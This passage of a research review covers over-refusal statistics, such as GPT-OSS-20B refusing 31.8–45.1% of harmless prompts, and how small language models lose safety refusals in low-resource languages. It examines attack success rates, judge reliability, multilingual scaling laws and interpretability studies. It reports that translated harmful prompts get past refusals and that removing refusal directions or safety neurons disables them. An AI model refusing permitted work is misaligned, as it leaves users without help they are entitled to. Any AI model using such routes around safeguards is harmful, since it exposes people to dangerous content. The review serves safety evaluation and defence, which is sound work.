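A model can also understand a request but carry it out badly. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports harmfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on long adversarial prompts. When the models didn't refuse, both averaged 73 out of 100 in English, but 51 and 55 in other languages. They probably followed the prompts less competently in those languages. Part of the drop may also come from the length limit, which cut off more answers outside English because other scripts need more tokens.

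### Refusing nearly everything

GPT-OSS-20B, the mid-sized model that answers nearly every harmful request with the same English sentence, has a low ASR for a different reason, which is that it refuses many requests, including harmless ones. Its ASR is at most 2% in every RefusEU language, but in MSafeTemp it refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts based on HarmBench and 45.1% of those based on WildGuardMix. Qwen3.5-27B does equally well on the translated HarmBench prompts and refuses few of the harmless ones, so a low ASR doesn't require refusing so many harmless prompts.

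These over-refusal rates are probably too high. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts who were native or fluent speakers check a sample of the prompts in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. If 35% of the "harmless" prompts are in fact harmful, GPT-OSS-20B's 31.8% could in principle consist entirely of correct refusals. Assuming the same share of bad labels, at least 10 points of the 45.1% would still be over-refusal.

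Small models can also refuse too often. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. Some small models may refuse when they can't understand a prompt. If so, poor comprehension would lower their ASR by causing extra refusals as well as nonsensical answers.

In African languages, off-target answers seem to be a bigger problem than refusals of harmless prompts. The models in *TukaBench* (2026) often refused about half of the harmless prompts, but they did so in English too. Off-target answers differed more clearly between the languages and were more common in the African ones.

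### Better measures

The simplest remedy is to add a third category, invalid, to safe and unsafe. An invalid answer is garbled or irrelevant, or shows that the model did not understand the prompt. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that Shen and others had already separated relevant answers from irrelevant ones in 2024. The scoring guide in *AfriGuard* (2026) also gives no credit for safety to an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent.

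The table below shows invented results for two models that each receive 100 harmful prompts in Swahili.

| | Refused | Harmful | Garbled | ASR | ASR among understood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| Large model | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 16% |

The small model has the lower attack success rate, but it understood only 50 of the prompts, assuming it understood the ones it refused. It answered 10 of those 50 harmfully, or 20%. The large model understood 95 and answered 15 of them harmfully, or about 16%, so it is safer on the prompts it understands.

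Some studies have the opposite problem. *Minionese* (2026) counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which would give the small model an ASR of 60% and the large one 20%. Two studies could therefore report ASRs of 10% and 60% for the same answers from the small model.

The ordinary ASR is still useful because it measures how often the model gives a harmful answer today, and garbled text is little help to an attacker. The ASR among understood prompts is a better guide to what would happen if the model learned more Swahili without learning to refuse in it. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, calls safety that comes from not understanding "robustness-by-failure". In several languages, the ASR rose when the models could follow the harmful instructions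 better.

Counting only the prompts a model understands creates another problem, because a small model may understand only the plainest requests, and these may be the easiest to refuse. Nawal and colleagues reduce it by comparing each group of requests with the same requests in English.

Neither three-way scoring nor the ASR among understood prompts catches a model that refuses everything. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use a measure that does:

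refusal selectivity = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses everything (100 − 100) and also for a model that answers everything with nonsense (0 − 0). In a test of three small models, Aziz and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so their selectivity there was about 34 points, which means they could still partly tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Selectivity doesn't show how many of the harmful prompts they didn't refuse got harmful answers and how many got nonsense.

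The ASR figures from RefusEU and MSafeTemp don't separate out invalid answers either. This is unlikely to overturn the Llama result on RefusEU, because the 8B already has the higher ASR in low-resource languages, and removing its invalid answers would only raise it. It matters more for the two Apertus models, which had nearly the same ASR in five African languages. If the 8B understood fewer of those prompts, the two models could still differ in safety.

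### Can automated judges tell the difference?

Most studies use another language model to classify each answer as a refusal, harmful or nonsense. That model may not understand the language well either. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use model judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. It finds inconsistent results, too much trust in the judges and widespread reliance on a single judge.

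Some judges do well when researchers compare them with native speakers. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge and native speakers rated answers as safe or unsafe, and their agreement was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, with a five-point harm scale, and it gave exactly the same score as a native speaker for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi.

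No native speakers were available to check the harm scores in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, so GPT-4o judged the answers again after they were translated into English. The two verdicts agreed for 72% to 95% of answers, but they could both be wrong in the same way. The judges' accuracy is therefore least tested in the languages that small models understand worst.

Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Minionese* translates answers into English before judging them, though translation can make garbled text look more coherent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids judges and measures how likely the model is to produce a refusal, but this misses refusals in an unexpected language, such as a French reply to a Twi prompt. Anyanwu and colleagues used human raters, whose agreement was at least 0.64 on the same scale, but qualified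 raters were scarce and each language had only two.

A judge's errors distort a comparison of model sizes most when they affect some sizes more than others. A judge that mistakes broken Yoruba for a polite refusal will overstate a small model's safety more than a large one's, and an agreement figure averaged over all the models won't show this. Researchers would need to check the judge separately on answers from small and large models.

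## How much model capacity does each added language cost?

Each added language takes little extra capacity, as measured by how well a model predicts text. By the most thorough estimate so far, a model that takes on ten times as many languages needs about 1.75 times as many parameters and 5.3 times as much training text to predict each language as well as before. The capacity explanation for missing refusals depends on small models lacking enough capacity for all their languages, and these figures suggest that the shortage is mild. However, the studies behind them did not test refusals, so they can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

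### Why languages help and hurt each other

When languages share a model's parameters, training on one can improve or worsen the model's performance in another. The model uses the same parameters to predict Spanish and Portuguese, which have similar grammar and many similar words, so training on Spanish text also improves its Portuguese. Spanish text improves its Thai much less, and a parameter change that improves either Spanish or Thai can make the other worse.

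Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

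Conneau and colleagues then gave the models more parameters as they added languages. The enlarged 30-language model did as well as the 7-language one, so a lack of capacity was at least part of the problem. The enlarged 100-language model still lagged behind. The researchers attributed this to its vocabulary, a fixed list of 150,000 word pieces that all its languages shared.

A model that trains on more languages may also see less text in each, so falling scores alone don't show that it lacks capacity. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of text per language constant. Its models read text as images, so a shared vocabulary couldn't explain a drop in scores either. Going from 4 languages to 16 still lowered scores in the original four on all five tests. Increasing the model from 86 million to 307 million parameters more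 than recovered the loss. This is good evidence that capacity matters, at least in models this small.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the effect of adding languages as an amount of text. They trained more than 10,000 models, covering 252 languages. For each language, they estimated how well a model would do with different amounts of text in that language alone. Then they added text from ten other languages and calculated how much single-language text would have given the same result.

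Adding a billion tokens from similar languages was like giving a language with a million tokens of its own 22% more text, but like taking away 63% of the text from a language with a billion. The largest gain was equivalent to 33% more text, and the largest loss to more than 85% less. Similar grammar mattered most for the gains, and shared vocabulary added little.

The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a 7-billion-parameter model, so the losses are probably much smaller in the models people use. But the languages with the most text lost the most, which is evidence against limited capacity as the explanation for missing refusals in Yoruba, a language with relatively little text.

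### The ATLAS scaling law

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It fits scaling laws to the results, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

To measure the curse of multilinguality, they trained models of many sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language. This formula fitted the results well:

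L(K, N, Dₜ) = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / Dₜ^β

- **L** is the loss in one language, called the target language.
- **K** is the number of languages in training.
- **N** is the number of parameters.
- **Dₜ** is the number of training tokens in the target language.
- **L∞** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **A** and **B** set the size of the two fractions, and **α** and **β** set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training text grow.
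- **φ** and **ψ** (phi and psi) set how the two fractions change as the number of languages grows.

The first fraction is the loss due to limited capacity, and the second is the loss due to limited text. With one language, K is 1 and the formula becomes a standard scaling law.

Longpre and colleagues found that φ, the exponent on the number of languages, is 0.11. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the term by about 1.29. This effect, called the curse of multilinguality, is small because φ is close to zero.

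The other exponent, ψ, is −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. The negative sign means that the model needs less text in each language when it is trained on more languages, because it learns from the others.

#### Four times as many languages

Suppose a developer wants to retrain a model on four times as many languages without increasing its loss in any of the old ones. If the original model used its compute efficiently, returning each of the two terms to its old value uses the least compute.

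The capacity term has grown by a factor of 4^φ, so N^α must grow by the same factor, which requires 4^(φ/α) times as many parameters. By the same reasoning, each language needs 4^(ψ/β) times as much text. With four times as many languages, the total text grows by a factor of 4^(1 + ψ/β).

Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. We can recover the exponents from these figures:

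φ/α = ln 1.4 / ln 4 ≈ 0.24

1 + ψ/β = ln 2.74 / ln 4 ≈ 0.73

Computing cost is roughly proportional to parameters times total text, so it should grow with an exponent of 0.24 + 0.73 = 0.97. This is the exponent that Longpre and colleagues report. The same exponents give the cost of ten times as many languages:

| | 4 times as many languages | 10 times as many languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 times | 1.75 times |
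| Total training text | 2.74 times | 5.3 times |
| Text per language | 32% less | 47% less |
| Computing cost | 3.8 times | 9.3 times |

A model with 4 billion parameters and 10 languages would therefore have to grow to about 7 billion parameters to serve 100, which is still small. The figure for 100 languages is an extrapolation, because the mixtures tested had at most 50. Going from 5 languages to 50 is within the tested range and requires the same proportional increase in size.

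Adding a language mostly requires more text and the computing time to train on it. For many languages, the text needed doesn't exist. The web archive used for ATLAS has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, or 0.03% as much. A developer can train the model on the same Swahili text many times, but the model learns less from each repetition, and the formula above doesn't account for this.

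#### What the law implies for small models

The formula does predict that small models suffer more from added languages. Ten times as many languages raise the capacity term by 29% at any size, but the term is larger in a small model to begin with. The exponents above put α at about 0.45, which would make the capacity term of an 8-billion-parameter model between two and three times that of a 70-billion-parameter one. The penalty for adding languages would be larger by the same factor. (This is another extrapolation, since none of the ATLAS models was much larger than 8 billion parameters.)

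However, this also means that going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion raises the capacity term far more than going from 10 languages to 100. If Llama 3.1 8B fails to refuse in Latvian because it lacks capacity, the main reason is more likely to be its small size than the number of languages it covers.

A developer building for phones may not be able to add any parameters, but extra text can sometimes make up for this. The ATLAS constants imply that, starting from an efficiently trained model, about ten times as much total text would compensate for covering ten times as many languages at the same size.

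But more text can compensate only up to a limit. Even unlimited text removes only the data term, and the capacity term has still grown by 29%. If the capacity term was already more than about 78% of the loss above L∞, it now exceeds the old total by itself, because 0.78 × 1.29 is slightly more than 1. No amount of text can then restore the old performance. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient for their size, which pushes them towards this limit. This is probably the strongest argument that small models really do run short of capacity.

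#### Which languages share the model

The formula treats all added languages alike, although some combine much better with each other than others do. Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others in a model with 2 billion parameters. On their scale, zero means adding the second language makes no difference, and a negative score means it slows learning. The average score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

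In most pairs, the two languages interfere with each other somewhat, even when they share a script. Some pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, help each other instead. English is one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every language tested. Badly matched languages interfere less in larger models, which again suggests that small models have more trouble with a diverse set of languages.

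### Adding capacity with mixture-of-experts models

So far, "parameters" has meant one number per model. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. Such a model has both a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and an active parameter count, which covers only what it uses for a given token.

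Mixture-of-experts models can add capacity without adding much computation. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra capacity makes it easier to add languages. They trained 64 models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts and up to 590 million active parameters. The router chose one expert for each token.

Dag and colleagues then compared the loss in the same 12 languages between models trained on only those 12 and models trained on 200, keeping the number of tokens in each of the 12 the same. In dense models, training on 200 languages raised the loss by 0.080, so the models gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average. In models with 32 experts, the increase was only 0.014, or 83% less. When they repeated the experiment at one model size with different random starting points, this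 reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

These results support the idea that languages compete for capacity, since adding capacity nearly removed the penalty. They are less helpful for phones, because a phone has to store all the experts, including the ones it isn't using. The version with 590 million active parameters and 32 experts has 9.7 billion parameters in total.

#### A good average does not protect every language

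Dag and colleagues also expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200 and asked how much more computation it would take to avoid making the original 50 worse. With 1.92 times as much, the average loss over those 50 languages returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse than before, offset by larger gains in the other 18. Matching or improving the old loss in all 50 took 2.32 times as much.

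The languages that got worse included both high-resource and low-resource ones. A developer who checks only the average could therefore add languages, see no change, and release a model that has become worse in most of the languages it already supported.

### Is there enough room to represent every language?

A model may also lack the room to represent the same meanings in many languages. A model turns text into lists of numbers called vectors, and the number of entries in a vector is its dimension. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the vector for "dog" is close to the one for the German "Hund". If every language needed its own share of the entries, a model would soon run out.

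Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved in August 2026 that this isn't necessary. They set three conditions for a perfect arrangement of the vectors:

- Within each language, the order of similarity between concepts is the same. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same is true of the German words.
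- A word is closer to its translation in any language than to a word for a different concept in any language.
- No two vectors are so close together that the model can't tell them apart.

To meet these conditions, they give each concept one vector and attach a short vector that identifies the language. "Dog" and "Hund" then share the concept part and differ only in the language part. The question becomes how many dimensions the language part needs.

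The language vectors have to be different enough to tell apart, but similar enough that translations stay close together. The number of vectors that can meet both requirements grows exponentially with the dimension, so the dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Doubling the number of languages adds about the same few dimensions, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Bafna and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do fundamentally better.

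By one calculation, 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all the languages in the world. The 8-billion-parameter model in ATLAS has vectors with 3,584 dimensions, so 30 dimensions are less than 1% of the space.

This proof rules out one simple version of the capacity explanation, in which a small model has no space left to place Swahili next to English, but it leaves other versions open. It shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that all languages express the same set of concepts. Finally, it doesn't account for the parameters a model needs to learn Swahili words and grammar, which it must know to put a Swahili sentence in the right place.

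Real models still get worse as languages are added. Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, which differed in how much text each language got and in which languages they tested. In four set-ups, every measure of the arrangement got worse as they added languages. In the other four, where the tested languages generally kept plenty of text, at least one measure held steady or improved. This suggests that the decline comes more from a shortage of data than from a shortage of space.

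Results from the image-reading models complicate this conclusion. Kesen and colleagues kept the amount of text per language constant, and translations still drifted apart in the final layer as the number of languages grew. The larger model did better on every test and brought translations closer together in its middle layers, but not in its final one. More capacity can therefore improve a model's scores without aligning its languages better in the final layer. A refusal learned in English may carry over to other languages only if they align in some layer.

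### From predicting text to refusing requests

None of these studies tested refusals, and Dag and colleagues state that they did not evaluate their models for safety. The curse of multilinguality could explain missing refusals in small models only if several other things were also true.

The difference between Llama 3.1 8B's refusals in English and in Latvian is far bigger than the scaling laws would suggest. For a shortage of capacity to explain it, a small increase in loss would have to cause a large increase in harmful answers. This is possible because loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of them are common. A model could predict everyday Latvian well without having learned the word for a nerve agent, and that word may be what makes a request harmful. If a shortage of capacity mainly affects rare words, it could affect refusals much more than it affects the average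 loss.

To explain the missing refusals, adding languages would also have to hurt performance in the languages where refusals go missing, and so far it seems to hurt the others at least as much. When Dag and colleagues went from 50 languages to 200 in dense models, the loss rose by 0.046 in high-resource languages and 0.022 in low-resource ones. With 32 experts, the low-resource languages improved. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that sharing a model hurts English the most. Competition between languages should therefore narrow the gap between English and Hausa in text prediction. It could still widen the gap in refusals, but only if the model's Hausa is so weak that getting slightly worse stops it from recognising harmful requests.

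Lower loss doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, tested three older families of models, with about 0.56 to 7.5 billion parameters, on sorting texts by topic in 204 languages. Within each family, all sizes were trained on the same text. The larger models were clearly better than the smaller ones when the prompt included two examples per topic, but hardly better when it included none. Dag and colleagues also got mixed results on practical tests. Extra experts helped 200-language models more than 12-language models on grammar, but less on choosing the right ending for a story.

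Finally, the shortage would have to affect post-training, which produces most refusals. The scaling laws describe only pretraining, so they don't show how much capacity a model needs to learn refusals in another language.

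## Where does a refusal get lost between languages inside a model?

A refusal often gets lost at the last step. When a small model answers a harmful request in Swahili, its internal activity usually still shows that the request resembles other harmful ones, but this signal is weaker than in English and often too weak to produce a refusal. It isn't known whether larger models have a stronger signal, because the detailed safety studies cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the best-known comparison of a larger model with a smaller one didn't concern safety.

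### From prompt to refusal

To refuse a harmful request in Swahili, a model has to understand the text, recognize that the request is harmful, and act on that recognition. A model that doesn't understand the text may produce nonsense. Failures at the other two steps look the same in the output, because the model answers the request in both cases.

Researchers try to tell these failures apart using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A model is a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5 7B, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 42 in Gemma 2 9B). Each token of the prompt starts as a vector, and every layer adjusts that vector using information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the stack, the last token's vector reflects much of the prompt. The model uses the final layer's version of this vector to choose the first word of its answer, so anything that leads to a refusal has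 to show up in the activations by then.

### The harmfulness score

Aziz and colleagues looked for signs of harm in these vectors with a simple method. They averaged the activations for many harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted. The result is a direction that points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. A new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along that direction:

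v = (H − N) / |H − N|

s(x) = h(x) · v

- **H** and **N** are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.
- **v** is the harmfulness direction. Dividing by |H − N|, the length of the difference, gives it a length of 1.
- **h(x)** is the activation for prompt x, at its last token in one chosen layer.
- **s(x)** is the score. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results.

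Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. If H is (5, 3) and N is (1, 0), then H − N is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

| | Activation | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 5.8 |
| English, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Swahili, harmful | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Swahili, harmless | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

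If the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, it refuses the harmful English prompt but answers the harmful Swahili one, even though the Swahili prompt scores well above its harmless counterpart. With a cut-off of 2, the model would handle all four prompts correctly.

### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Real models behave much like this. Aziz and colleagues took the direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others. They classified languages by resource level using the same Common Crawl thresholds as Deng and colleagues, and the six low-resource ones were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

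The first step was to check that the direction affects refusals. Removing it from the activations reduced refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Llama and Gemma.

They then tested whether the score could separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. Yet the models refused only about half as many harmful prompts in the low-resource languages (43.9%) as in the high-resource ones.

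Refusals were probably lost in the low-resource languages because harmful prompts scored lower there on average. In Qwen, artificially raising the scores restored many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger increase than the high-resource ones. A cut-off taken from high-resource languages also worked poorly in Qwen and Llama, but one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to correct it.

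The paper's title calls these "action failures, not representation failures", which is a little too strong, because a low score could mean that the model represents the harm only weakly. The test was also fairly easy. The harmful prompts came from standard attack datasets and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a model could separate many of them by a few alarming words. The matched prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues built, which differ only in the harmful terms, would be a harder test.

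Google Translate produced the non-English prompts, but the result doesn't depend entirely on machine translation. Aziz and colleagues also used IndoSafety, a set of prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages such as Javanese. The models refused only 6% to 16% of these harmful prompts. With one labelled example of each kind, the best classifiers of the activations still averaged 0.89 accuracy for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma, but only 0.71 for Llama. Guessing gives 0.5.

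### Three models that fail differently

The average of 43.9% hides large differences between models of about the same size:

| | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |

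In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one. Gemma refused 72.7% of the harmful prompts and 14.4% of the harmless ones. Gemma has slightly more parameters, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large.

The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain refusal rates either. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 75.2% in Greek, a medium-resource one.

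(The true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably a little lower. In a check of 600 answers, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted 146 refusals where people counted 127.)

Aziz and colleagues also tried to find out which step was failing. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and raised the harmfulness score of every prompt it flagged. If the model still answered a flagged prompt, it was probably failing to act on the harm. If the classifier missed the prompt, the activations may not have represented the harm clearly. The table shows shares of all harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages.

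| | Flagged as harmful | Flagged, but still not refused | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 26.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Gemma refused nearly every prompt that scored high enough to be flagged. Qwen's main problem was failing to refuse flagged prompts, and it still answered 30% of them. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen answered most of them. Llama had problems with both detecting harmful prompts and refusing flagged ones.

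This way of dividing the failures is rough. The classifier is simple and may miss information about harm that the model holds. Raising one score may also fail to trigger a refusal for reasons unrelated to how the model normally acts on harm. Still, any explanation based on size has to account for why three models of similar size lose refusals in different ways.

General ability in the language doesn't explain the differences. On the multiple-choice test Global MMLU, the three models scored between 23% and 35% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing would give 25%. Gemma refused the most but had the lowest average score. The way the researchers ran the test may have lowered the scores, but it seems a model can detect harm even with limited ability in the language.

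### PolyRefuse and the overlap explanation

The prompts in this study extend PolyRefuse, a dataset from an earlier paper that gave a different explanation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were roughly parallel. Removing the English one made models, including the mid-sized Qwen2.5 14B, answer far more harmful prompts in the other languages too. So these models seem to have one refusal mechanism that most languages share.

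Wang and colleagues concluded that refusals fail outside English because harmful and harmless prompts overlap more in other languages. They measured the overlap with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A higher score means the groups are more clearly separated.

| | Separation, English | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba | Harmful answered, English | Harmful answered, German | Harmful answered, Yoruba |
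|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

This explanation fits only Gemma's results. In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts are further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet both models answer most of the harmful Yoruba prompts and few of the harmful German ones.

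Lower scores could explain the Yoruba result, because two groups of prompts can stay well apart even when both score lower. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones, which fits this explanation. When they shifted the activations of these answered prompts towards those of the refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of them in each of six languages, which did not include Yoruba.

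The two papers differ on how often Gemma fails. Wang and colleagues found that it answered 56.6% of harmful Yoruba prompts, while Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 66.6%. They used different judges, and their results show that refusal rates in Yoruba are uncertain even for the same model and dataset.

### Neurons that languages share

A second approach is to study the neurons that do the model's computing. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in English and six other languages: Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They define a "neuron" as a single row or column in the parameters of the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

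Each neuron's effect on the model's output was estimated separately for each language, using 802 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. A language's safety neurons are those that ranked in the top 3% for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons in English.

Attack success rates were lower in languages with more safety neurons and in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. Zhang and colleagues describe the first relationship as clear but don't give a correlation coefficient, and seven languages are too few to estimate one precisely.

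The direction of cause is also uncertain. If a model rarely refuses in Bengali, a search for neurons that matter for refusals will find fewer of them in that language, so the small number could be a result of weak refusals as well as a cause.

Switching neurons off gives better evidence that the safety neurons, including the shared ones, help the model refuse. Disabling all the safety neurons raised ASR by 26 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model and test, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 3. Disabling only the shared neurons raised ASR in the non-English languages by 6 to 12 points, while the random control changed it by less than 1.5.

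These results suggest that other languages rely only partly on the safety neurons they share with English, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reliance is strict. Disabling the shared neurons had between about a sixth and just over a third of the effect of disabling all the safety neurons. This comparison is approximate because the figures for all the safety neurons include English. The remaining safety neurons seem to matter too, and may differ from language to language.

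### Where in the model languages meet

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break an activation down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. At each layer and in each of eight languages, Upadhyaya and Sikdar picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

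These features predicted almost nothing in the early layers and were most informative in the last third of the model. But languages shared them most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and in the late layers of Qwen. The layers where languages share the most are therefore not always the ones where the model forms its answer.

This suggests that a model might register harm in the middle layers, in a form that many languages share, but fail to turn it into a refusal in later layers that depend more on the language. Aziz and colleagues measured harmfulness scores in layers in the first half or near the middle of each model, so the scores would reflect the harm before this failure.

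In the late layers of all three models, English features overlapped least with those of other languages. In Qwen, the overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.125 on a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (all shared), while the overlap between Indonesian and Vietnamese reached 0.598. This is discouraging for developers who train refusals in English and hope they spread to other languages. The low overlap is consistent with the finding that the refusal directions are roughly parallel, because a direction averages over everything in an activation, while the overlap counts only five features.

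In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features that predict harmful answers point in similar directions to the features that identify the language. The directions are much less similar in Gemma, which also refuses far more reliably in low-resource languages. This is what one would expect if Gemma's response to harm depended less on the language, but three models are too few to establish that. Gemma's autoencoders also came from a different source, which could affect the comparison.

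Upadhyaya and Sikdar didn't test any of the six low-resource languages above, and they caution that their findings may not hold for models of other sizes.

### Where size could enter

Taken together, these studies suggest how a shortage of capacity might lead to missing refusals:

less capacity → less sharing between languages → lower harmfulness scores → fewer refusals

No study has tested this whole chain, but there is some evidence about each link.

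#### Does less capacity mean less sharing?

Larger models probably share more of their features between languages, though the evidence comes mostly from research outside safety. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

In the full paper, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. They compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which measures how much two texts have in common regardless of meaning. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in the larger model, especially for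 languages without a common alphabet, such as English and Chinese.

Neither the paragraphs nor the measurement concerned refusing requests. The comparison also covers only two models, which may differ in training as well as size, and three languages, all with plentiful text.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the measured overlap rises with the length of the text. This could mean that the measure picks up features unrelated to meaning, or that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text.

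To find out, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs matched, and less when they were unrelated. Both results favour the second explanation, though Jermyn and Gurnee present the work as preliminary. Length probably doesn't undermine the comparison of model sizes as long as both models read the same paragraphs. But it may matter for refusals, because many harmful prompts are a single sentence, and for those the languages would have less in common than the paragraph figures suggest.

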